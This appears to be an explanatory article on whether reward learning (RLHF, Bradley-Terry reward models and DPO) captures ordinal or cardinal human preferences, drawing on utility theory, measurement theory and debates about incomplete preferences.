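# Ordinal and cardinal representations of human values in reward learning

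## What are ordinal and cardinal preferences, and how does reward learning use them?

Reward learning trains an AI system on human judgments instead of a goal that programmers write down. People compare two of the system's outputs at a time and pick the better one. A statistical model converts their choices into a number for each output, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The choices contain ordinal information (which option is better), and the numbers also contain cardinal information (how much better it is).

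An example with three answers and one annotator (someone a developer pays to judge outputs) illustrates the difference between ordinal and cardinal preferences. Suppose the question is how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives a dangerous figure in misspelt prose. Answer B gives the same figure with the spelling corrected. Answer C gives the right figure. The annotator prefers B to A, C to B, and C to A.

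Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C fit these judgments, and so do scores of 0, 1 and 6, because both sets put the answers in the same order. With (0, 1, 2), correcting the dose (the step from B to C) adds as much to the score as correcting the spelling (the step from A to B), while with (0, 1, 6) it adds five times as much. Most people would presumably find (0, 1, 6) closer to the truth, but they would be relying on something other than the three comparisons.

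### Preference relations and utility functions

Economists and philosophers describe such judgments with a preference relation, written $A \preceq B$ when a person considers B at least as good as A. The person strictly prefers B if $A \preceq B$ holds and $B \preceq A$ does not, and is indifferent if both hold. The relation is complete if the person can compare every pair of options, meaning that at least one of $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq A$ always holds. It is transitive if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$ together imply $A \preceq C$.

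A utility function $u$ gives each option a number, and it represents the preference relation if $u(A) \le u(B)$ holds exactly when $A \preceq B$ does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, such a function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. One way to build it is to give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If C is preferred to B and B to A, then A, B and C get 1, 2 and 3. No utility function can represent cyclic preferences. If an annotator preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, the numbers would have to satisfy $u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A)$, which is impossible.

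Either condition can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry mentions a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function represents them in the sense just defined.

How far can the numbers change while still representing the same thing? For an ordinal utility function, a long way. Any strictly increasing rescaling preserves the ranking, so (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 6) and (−50, 3, 3.01) are equally good descriptions of the annotator's order. A cardinal utility function leaves much less freedom. The only permitted change is

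$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

which stretches the whole scale and moves its zero. It turns (0, 1, 2) into (10, 13, 16), say, and the two gaps stay equal. No choice of $a$ and $b$ turns (0, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 6).

These rules rest on a classification by the psychologist Stevens (1946), who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the transformations that leave them intact. The hardness of minerals was a standard example of an ordinal scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which is what "cardinal" means here. Equal differences are meaningful on an interval scale, but the zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Likewise, a cardinal score of 6 does not mean that an answer is six times as good as one that scores 1.

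Stevens also tied each kind of scale to the statistics that suit it. The item at the median of a set stays there under any order-preserving change, but the item at the mean stays there only under the changes that an interval scale permits. This matters when a system's behaviour is partly random. If answers A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, a system that always gives B and a system that gives A half the time and C half the time both average 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 6, the mixed system wins by 3 to 1, and with scores of 0, 1 and 1.5, it loses by 0.75 to 1. All three sets of scores rank the answers the same way, so averages of ordinal numbers can favour either system depending on which numbers are chosen. Stevens did not want to outlaw averaging ordinal data, since psychologists did it all the time and often learned something from it, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that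 the true intervals are unequal.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of reward learning for language models, depends on such an average. Its modern version began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and players of Atari games by showing people two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some domains, and the comparisons were as useful for learning what people preferred. A typical judgment took a contractor three to five seconds. Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. The researchers recorded equal pairs as a half-and-half split and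 left out incomparable pairs, which removed any evidence against completeness before they fitted the model.

Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. The result is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where a policy is a system seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and an annotator picks one. Some developers also ask how strongly the annotator prefers it. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", according to Lambert's RLHF course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. But Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces such labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

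To get from labels to scores, developers need a hypothesis about how scores produce choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It states that the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ are the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. A function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in this way is a link function, and the logistic function is one choice among several.

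The model is much older than machine learning. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo used it for chess in the 1920s and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to it through taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) described the method as one for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available". His worked example turns tasters' comparisons of four variants of one product into numerical ratings. Variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted ratings were 0.5193 for variant 2 and 0.1082 for variant 1. In Bradley's notation, a variant's chance of winning is its own rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, which predicts 116 wins out of 140 for variant 2. The logarithms of the ratings are the scores in the formula above, and they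 lie 1.57 apart. Nobody compared variants 3 and 4 with each other, but their ratings imply that variant 3 would win 62% of the time.

In RLHF a neural network called the reward model takes the place of the table of ratings. It is often a copy of the language model with one more layer on top, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise the logistic loss

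$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one that the annotator rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 higher, that comparison adds 0.31 to the total before averaging. If it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the comparison adds 1.31.

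This step turns comparisons into magnitudes. Each label contains only an order, but over many labels the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed proportions. The size of a fitted gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other. If annotators pick C over B in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If they pick C in 99.3% of comparisons, it is about 5. The data can thus distinguish (0, 1, 2) from (0, 1, 6) by how consistently annotators pick C over B.

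The resulting numbers are cardinal, but they are more rigid than a cardinal scale has to be, because doubling every reward changes the predicted probabilities, turning a 73% preference into an 88% preference. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities, which is why Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards to an average of zero. It is also why the best-fitting reward is unique only once its value is fixed for one reference response, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out.

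### From a reward model to a policy

In the last stage, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The expression on the left is the expected reward, which is a mean in Stevens's sense and so presupposes that the gaps between rewards are meaningful. The other term is a charge for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

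$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

In words: draw a response from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Developers include the term because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it learned from, and because without it the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The weight $\beta$ is the price per unit of divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. (Notation varies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use $\beta$ for the inverse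 of this quantity.)

The problem has an exact solution, at least for a policy flexible enough to take any shape:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula divides each response's reward by $\beta$, takes the exponential, and multiplies the result by the response's reference probability. Dividing by $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each of the three paracetamol answers a third of the time, the formula yields the following probabilities.

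| Scores of A, B and C | Rate at which C beats B under Bradley-Terry | Probability of A, B and C after training | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 73% | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.27 |
| (0, 1, 6) | 99.3% | 0.2%, 0.7%, 99.1% | 1.04 |

The ranking is the same in both rows and the policies are very different. With (0, 1, 2) the system still gives a dangerous dose one time in three. With (0, 1, 6) it does so less than one time in a hundred. Dividing the solution for C by the solution for B shows where the difference comes from. Let $p$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers C to B. Training multiplies the odds of producing C instead of B by

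$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_C - r_B}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A gap of 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A small error in a gap can therefore matter more when optimisation is stronger.

### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO) that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. They solved the formula for the optimal policy backwards, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

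$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $h(y)$ for what remains, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, with the policy in training in place of the optimal one. The logistic loss then becomes

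$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)\big],$$

which developers can minimise by ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning.

DPO removes the separate reward model but still uses the logistic function to convert the proportion of people who choose a response into a distance, now between log-probabilities in the policy. If annotators choose C over B 73% of the time, a perfect DPO fit changes the odds of C over B by the same factor as RLHF with a perfect reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also lists the conversion of pairwise preferences into pointwise rewards as an approximation that DPO retains.

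### Whether the magnitudes mean anything

Both methods therefore depend on numbers that no annotator supplied. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a reason to doubt that these numbers reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. The choice frequencies are close to 100% in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements the same importance. People may often agree more consistently about more important differences, but the formula doesn't require this. Real datasets also typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so the choice frequency that is supposed to determine the reward gap isn't observed.

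Training uses the fitted magnitudes even if they correspond to nothing, or to something other than how much people care. One network has to answer every prompt, so an improvement on one prompt can make another worse, and the fitted gaps help determine how much of one is given up for the other. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell. Some of that may be ordinary training noise. But if the paracetamol question was among the 27%, and the system gained a spelling correction elsewhere in exchange, no one could have known from the comparisons alone that this was a bad trade.

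## Do human values support more than comparisons?

Calling that a bad trade assumes that a dangerous dose matters more than a misspelling. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but from the 1930s on, most economists preferred to avoid such assumptions. Some thought that preferences are just rankings, so there is no fact about how much more the dose matters. Others thought that there may be such a fact, but that it can never be learned from people's choices.

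*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) splits ordinalism into three claims: that utility numbers merely represent preferences, that preferences merely put options in order, and that an observer can learn only that order from choices. Someone can accept the first claim and still hold that preferences have strengths. A separate question, and the most important one for reward learning, is whether anyone could learn those strengths from people's choices.

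### The ordinalist case

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto thought that satisfaction comes in amounts, but he made measuring it unnecessary. According to Mornati's *Vilfredo Pareto* (2020), a paper that Pareto prepared for a Lausanne student association in December 1898 treated pleasure and pain as quantities, but added that recognising a quantity is different from measuring it. Earlier economists had started from the extra utility of one more unit of a good, which nobody could observe. Pareto started from indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of two goods that a person finds equally good. An economist can draw them by asking which combinations are equally good, without asking why or how much better some combinations are than others. The economist can then give the curves any numbers, as long as preferred curves get higher ones.

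Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on this basis. As far as behaviour could show, any increasing series of numbers "would do absolutely as well as any other". They replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, which is the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another. Suppose a shopper would need three apples to make up for a lost loaf, and a loaf costs as much as two apples. She gains by giving up apples for bread, and she goes on doing so until her rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices. In symbols, the rate for quantities $x$ and $y$ of two goods is

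$$\frac{\partial u/\partial x}{\partial u/\partial y}.$$

Replacing $u$ with an increasing function $f(u)$ multiplies both derivatives by $f'(u)$, which cancels, so the shopper buys the same things whichever numbering an economist uses.

This shows that demand theory does not need magnitudes and that purchases under certainty do not reveal them, but it doesn't show that people lack preferences of different strengths. Baccelli and Mongin observe that economists nevertheless moved from the claim about utility to a claim about preference. In 1939 Hicks wrote that "we start off from the indifference map alone; nothing more can be allowed". On this view, a person cannot meaningfully say that she prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than she prefers tea to herbal tea, although most listeners would understand her.

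Robbins (1932) argued that evidence can settle disagreements about one person's preferences, but not about how much satisfaction different people get. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers $n$ to $m$, they can ask A or watch A choose. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, neither A's testimony nor B's will settle it, and a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Most economists came to accept this position, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

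Robbins's argument concerns comparisons between people and has much less force when applied to one person's preferences. According to the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, Robbins later admitted that he could judge his preference for a Rembrandt over a Holbein to be far weaker than his preference for a Holbein over a Munnings, and he did not see how to reconcile this with ordinalism. Twenty years earlier, the Polish economist Oskar Lange had proposed accepting such judgments but classing them as introspection, because acts of choice reveal only the ranking. This keeps the ordinalist claim about choices but gives up the one about preferences.

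### Finding a utility with gambles

Hicks and Allen named the theory of risk as one of two fields in which the ordinal approach would be especially useful. Ten years later, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used risk to bring cardinal utility back. They considered preferences between lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. In its modern form, their theorem requires these preferences to meet the following conditions.

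- The preferences are complete and transitive, for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.
- They are continuous: if a person prefers C to B and B to A, then some lottery between C and A is exactly as good as B.
- They satisfy independence: if a person prefers lottery $P$ to lottery $Q$, she still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with any other lottery $R$.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function with this property has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

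The annotator from the paracetamol example can show how the measurement works. She prefers C (the right dose) to B (the dangerous dose, spelled correctly) and B to A (the dangerous dose, misspelt). Offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. When $p$ is 0 she takes B, and when $p$ is 1 she takes the lottery. Raise $p$ until she no longer minds which she gets, and suppose that this happens at one sixth. The two options must then have equal expected utility:

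$$u(B) = \tfrac{1}{6}\,u(C) + \tfrac{5}{6}\,u(A).$$

Setting $u(A) = 0$ and $u(C) = 6$ gives $u(B) = 1$, so her utilities are (0, 1, 6). If she had been indifferent at a probability of one half, they would have been (0, 1, 2), up to the choice of unit. The ranking is the same in both cases, but we can tell them apart by her answer to one question about probabilities.

Independence justifies averaging the numbers. Suppose the annotator faces a lottery that gives B half the time and C half the time. She considers B as good as a one-sixth chance of C, so by independence she can replace B with that chance inside the larger lottery. Her total chance of C is now $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac16 + \tfrac12$, or about 58%, with A otherwise. She should therefore prefer a 60% chance of C to the lottery, and the lottery to a 55% chance. The same substitution reduces every lottery over the three answers to a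 single chance of getting C instead of A, and the lottery's expected utility is six times that chance.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that the ranking of lotteries is still only a ranking. The exponential of expected utility represents it just as well, although it is not itself an expected value. The function $u$ is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and a shift only if the representation must have the expected-utility form. They call such a function relatively cardinal.

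The measurement was also hard to carry out. Baccelli and Mongin recount that the philosopher Patrick Suppes tried it in 1957 with Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel, using bets of a few cents. The experimenters needed an event that subjects would treat as exactly even, but subjects seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die showed an odd or an even number. So the experimenters used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. Even then, the data did not settle whether people maximise expected utility. Moscati (2017), in *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985*, describes how confidence in the 1950s gave way to scepticism from the mid-1970s, about both the theory and the utilities experimenters obtained with it.

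### Attitudes to risk and strength of preference

Even a perfect measurement of this kind might not measure the strength of someone's preferences. Suppose a woman is indifferent between £250 for certain and a coin toss for £1,000 or nothing. The function $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ fits, since the square root of 250 is half the square root of 1,000. The first £250 may matter to her as much as the next £750 would, or every pound may matter equally and she may dislike gambling. Even if the function describes all her choices between lotteries, those choices fit both explanations, and anyone who reads the strength of her preferences from the curve is assuming the first.

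Daniel Ellsberg pressed the distinction in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), arguing that the new utility came from a different operation than the utility of the older economists and need not agree with it. Baccelli and Mongin credit Luce and Raiffa (1957) with a short argument to the same effect. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $w$ or $z$ to an even chance of $y$ or $x$. Then

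$$\tfrac12 u(w) + \tfrac12 u(z) > \tfrac12 u(y) + \tfrac12 u(x),$$

which rearranges to $u(w) - u(x) > u(y) - u(z)$. It is tempting to conclude that the person prefers $w$ to $x$ more strongly than $y$ to $z$. The algebra is correct, but utility differences can mean only what the axioms put into them, and none of the axioms mentions the strength of a preference. Confusion on the subject lasted long enough that Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, went back over the two men's own passages on utility because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing.

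The two kinds of number can still be the same up to a positive scale factor and a shift, and Bouyssou and Vansnick give necessary and sufficient conditions for this in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*. The natural condition is that a person who finds the step from $x$ to $w$ larger than the step from $z$ to $y$ also prefers an even chance of $w$ or $z$ to an even chance of $y$ or $x$. Some people may find this reasonable, but a cautious person can reject it without breaking any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so it needs its own defence.

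The objection is less serious for reward learning than it might seem, because RLHF maximises expected reward over a policy's random outputs. A person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are, by construction, the right numbers for determining which random mixture of responses she would choose, whether they reflect her caution about risk, how much she cares about the outcomes, or both. They become doubtful when developers use them to decide which person's gain matters more. Ordinary preference data also contain no lotteries, because annotators compare two finished responses and are never asked what chance of a bad one they would accept.

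### Measuring differences directly

Can anyone measure strength of preference without gambles? Pareto had remarked in passing that a consumer might know whether he is more satisfied by passing from $x$ to $w$ or from $z$ to $y$, but had set the idea aside because such judgments lacked precision. Lange revived it in 1934 with a faulty proof, and the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound one in 1936. Alt took as basic a relation between pairs of options. Write $wx \succeq yz$ when a person's preference for $w$ over $x$ is at least as strong as her preference for $y$ over $z$. Given suitable axioms, there is a utility function such that

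$$wx \succeq yz \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(w) - u(x) \ge u(y) - u(z),$$

and within this format it is unique up to a positive constant and a shift.

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a system of such axioms in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Under one axiom, if replacing $x$ with $w$ is a larger gain than some other change, then going back from $w$ to $x$ is a larger loss than undoing that other change. Under another, if two steps are each at least as large as their counterparts, their total is at least as large too. The options must also be varied enough to supply steps of matching size, and no gap may be so large that equal steps never cover it. Values can then be measured as lengths are with a ruler. If the unit is the improvement from A to B, the corrected spelling, we find an answer that is better than B by the same amount, then another that is better than that one by the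 same amount, and count the steps until we reach C. Five steps from B to C would give (0, 1, 6).

Judgments about strength of preference can come from choices rather than introspection. In 1955, Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed asking a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer whether she would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that such exchanges are both genuine choices and evidence about strength of preference, which they think neither lotteries nor choice frequencies provide. They also see difficulties, because an experimenter has to force the exchanges that leave subjects worse off, and subjects need a material reason to answer truthfully. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried the method.

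Even judgments about strength can be represented in more than one way. If differences in $u$ represent the judgments, then ratios of $e^{u}$ represent them equally well. For example, ratios of Bradley's food ratings carry the same information as differences between the logarithms of those ratings. The data do not determine whether the gap between two options is really a difference or a ratio, but the judgments about strength are still real. We only need to specify whether to read the numbers through their differences or their ratios.

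Gérard Debreu found a way to obtain equal intervals from a plain ranking, provided that the options have several attributes. His *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) gives conditions under which the utility of an option is a sum with one term for each attribute,

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Suppose an annotator scores answers for clarity and also cares whether they cite a source. She thinks adding a source just makes up for a drop in clarity from 5 to 3, and also just makes up for a drop from 3 to 0. Her comparisons of whole answers are therefore enough to show that the two drops are equally large for her, even though one is 2 points on her clarity scale and the other is 3.

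When three or more attributes matter, the main condition for representing a person's preferences as a sum of terms, one per attribute, is that her trade-offs among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. Preferences over answers to questions often violate this condition. For example, a reader would probably want the right dose of paracetamol stated clearly but might want a dangerous dose stated obscurely, so the value of clarity depends on accuracy. When the condition holds, the terms are fixed apart from their zeros and a common unit, and they describe how the person trades one attribute for another. Treating them as a measure of how strongly she feels requires a separate assumption, because any increasing function of the sum gives the same ranking of answers.

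### Numbers for feelings

Surveys ask people directly to put a number on how they feel. Economists have argued about whether it is valid to average the replies, and Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue against it in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Respondents choose among ordered categories such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". To compare two groups, researchers commonly assume that underlying happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimate the two averages. But any stretching of the underlying scale that keeps everyone in the same order is consistent with the same replies, and it can change which group has the higher average.

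Suppose that happiness follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The first group is happier on average. Now replace each person's happiness $h$ with $e^{h}$, and move the boundaries between the survey categories in the same way. Every respondent gives the same reply as before. The mean of $e^{h}$ is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h$. This comes to 4.5 for the first group and 6.9 for the second, so the second group is now happier on average. A transformation of this family can reverse the order of any two such groups unless their standard deviations are equal. Bond and Lang found that they could reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including work on whether people become happier as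 their country becomes richer.

In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald defend numerical ratings of feelings, though they grant that no true scale of feeling exists. They used surveys that followed people in three countries over four decades, with roughly 700,000 observations, to test whether ratings predict what people do next. People who gave low ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave, and a single rating predicted such behaviour better than a set of economic and social variables combined. The relationship was close to linear, so a one-point fall anywhere on the scale went with a similar rise in the chance of leaving.

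The straight line is evidence that people don't use the numbers arbitrarily. It does not refute Bond and Lang, because the chance of leaving is not a scale of feeling. If feelings were a curved function of the ratings, and the chance of leaving were a curved function of feelings that cancelled out the first curve, the data would look the same. Kaiser and Oswald have shown that equal steps in the ratings have roughly equal consequences for behaviour, which is enough for some purposes, such as predicting who will resign.

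Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer's *Happy Times* (2023) used response times as evidence about the scale underlying people's ratings. It assumed that people answer faster when their feelings lie further from the boundary between two categories. The results of its online survey contradicted the conventional assumptions about the shape of the scale in some cases, but on the whole they supported the qualitative conclusions that researchers had drawn from those assumptions. Extra data can therefore rule out some scales that the ratings alone would allow.

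### Preferences that leave options unranked

The discussion so far has assumed that people can rank any two options. In a letter to Luce that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, the statistician Leonard Savage described a boy who finds this difficult. The boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. He does not hesitate between the two bicycles. Suppose he would choose the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores would then place the pony 0.2 above the ordinary bicycle and the better bicycle 0.2 above the pony. The resulting gap of 0.4 between the bicycles predicts that he would choose the better one only 60% of the time, but he always chooses it.

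Savage's example was an objection to reading choice frequencies as differences in utility, which have to add up. Philosophers use similar cases in the small-improvement argument, which aims to show that in some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. For a boy who has no leaning either way, the argument is as follows.

1. The pony is not better for the boy than the bicycle, and the bicycle is not better than the pony.
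2. The bicycle with a new bell is better than the bicycle without it.
3. The bicycle with the bell is still not better than the pony.
4. If the pony and the plain bicycle were equally good, anything better than the plain bicycle would also be better than the pony.
5. So the pony and the plain bicycle are not equally good.

Together with the first step, this means that none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds between them. One could object that one of them is in fact better and the boy doesn't know which he would like more. Ruth Chang answers this objection in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) with the example of someone comparing coffee and tea only by which tastes better to her. The drinker can taste both, and she is the authority on which she prefers the taste of. If neither tastes better to her, and a slightly more fragrant tea does not taste better than the coffee either, it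 is hard to see what she could be ignorant of.

Chang holds that such options are on a par, a fourth way for two things to compare, rather than incomparable. Her argument starts with a very bad artist in Michelangelo's field, to whom Mozart is clearly superior, and imagines him improving in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. The weakness is that the same kind of argument can be used to "prove" that a man with no hair is not bald. John Broome has argued instead that "better than" is vague, with no sharp boundary, and that it is indeterminate whether the pony is better. His reading avoids a fourth relation, but like Chang's, it leaves no definite ranking for a reward to record.

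Economists had meanwhile worked out what happens to expected utility when completeness fails. Robert Aumann, who considered it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, dropped it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Under Aumann's weaker conditions there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers. But one cannot argue backwards from the numbers, because unranked options get numbers too, and one of these may well be higher. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed this defect in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$. A person considers lottery $P$ at least as good as lottery $Q$ exactly when

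$$\mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If the functions disagree, she has no ranking.

A single score loses information that the set records. For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot for comments on a first novel and values both candour and warmth, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. The chatbot could send a frank critique, an encouraging note, or the same note with a helpful suggestion added.

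| Response | Utility if candour has priority | Utility if warmth has priority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank critique | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging note | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging note with a suggestion | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Both utility functions rank the longer note, which adds the suggestion, above the shorter one, so the author prefers it. The functions conflict on how the critique compares with each note, so she does not rank it against either. Averaging them produces a tie between the critique and the short note and places the longer note above the critique, a preference she does not have. Each column still contains cardinal information because it determines which gambles between the responses would be acceptable from that point of view. A person's preferences can therefore include cardinal information that a ranking lacks and still leave some pairs of responses unranked.

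A reward model cannot represent two responses as incomparable. If annotators who cannot rank them have to pick one and split evenly, the model gives both the same reward, as it would if everyone had found them equally good. Leaving such pairs out of the data, as Christiano and colleagues did, does not record that they are incomparable either.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues give incomplete preferences as one of several reasons to stop treating a scalar reward as a representation of human values. They argue that a rational person need not behave as if she maximised one utility function, and they point to richer representations, such as rewards with several components. They also argue that preferences leave out the reasons and values people form them from. They propose aligning AI systems with standards that suit each system's role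 and that the people affected could agree on, instead of with anyone's preferences as such.

The argument from incompleteness supports the richer representation more directly than it supports the broader proposal. A system with both columns of the table could rule out the short note, because the longer one is better on either view. It would still have to send the novelist either the critique or the longer note, and her preferences do not determine which. A standard for how an editor should treat a beginner could settle the choice, as could asking her which kind of comment she wants.

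## When is a ranking enough to choose the best behaviour?

If a person can rank every pair of responses without error, her ranking is enough to choose the best of several outcomes, as long as each outcome is certain and all of them are available. This is because the top option stays on top under any increasing rescaling of her utilities. A chatbot that could give any response to any prompt would therefore need only the ranking, since the best policy would give each prompt its top-ranked response, however narrowly that response beat the others.

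A ranking is also enough to choose between some policies that are less than ideal. Suppose one policy gives the paracetamol answers A, B and C (from worst to best) 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another gives them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. The first policy gives C instead of A in a tenth of cases and is otherwise the same, so it has higher expected utility whatever numbers we assign to the answers, as long as they match the ranking. A policy that does better on some prompts and no worse on the rest is also better overall. The sizes of the gaps in utility between answers start to matter when a policy does better in some cases and worse in others.

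### Gambles

Expected utilities are averages, so they depend on the gaps between utilities as well as the ranking. If answers A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1, a gamble with even chances of A and C has a higher expected utility than B. Raising B's utility to 0.8 makes B the better choice without changing the ranking.

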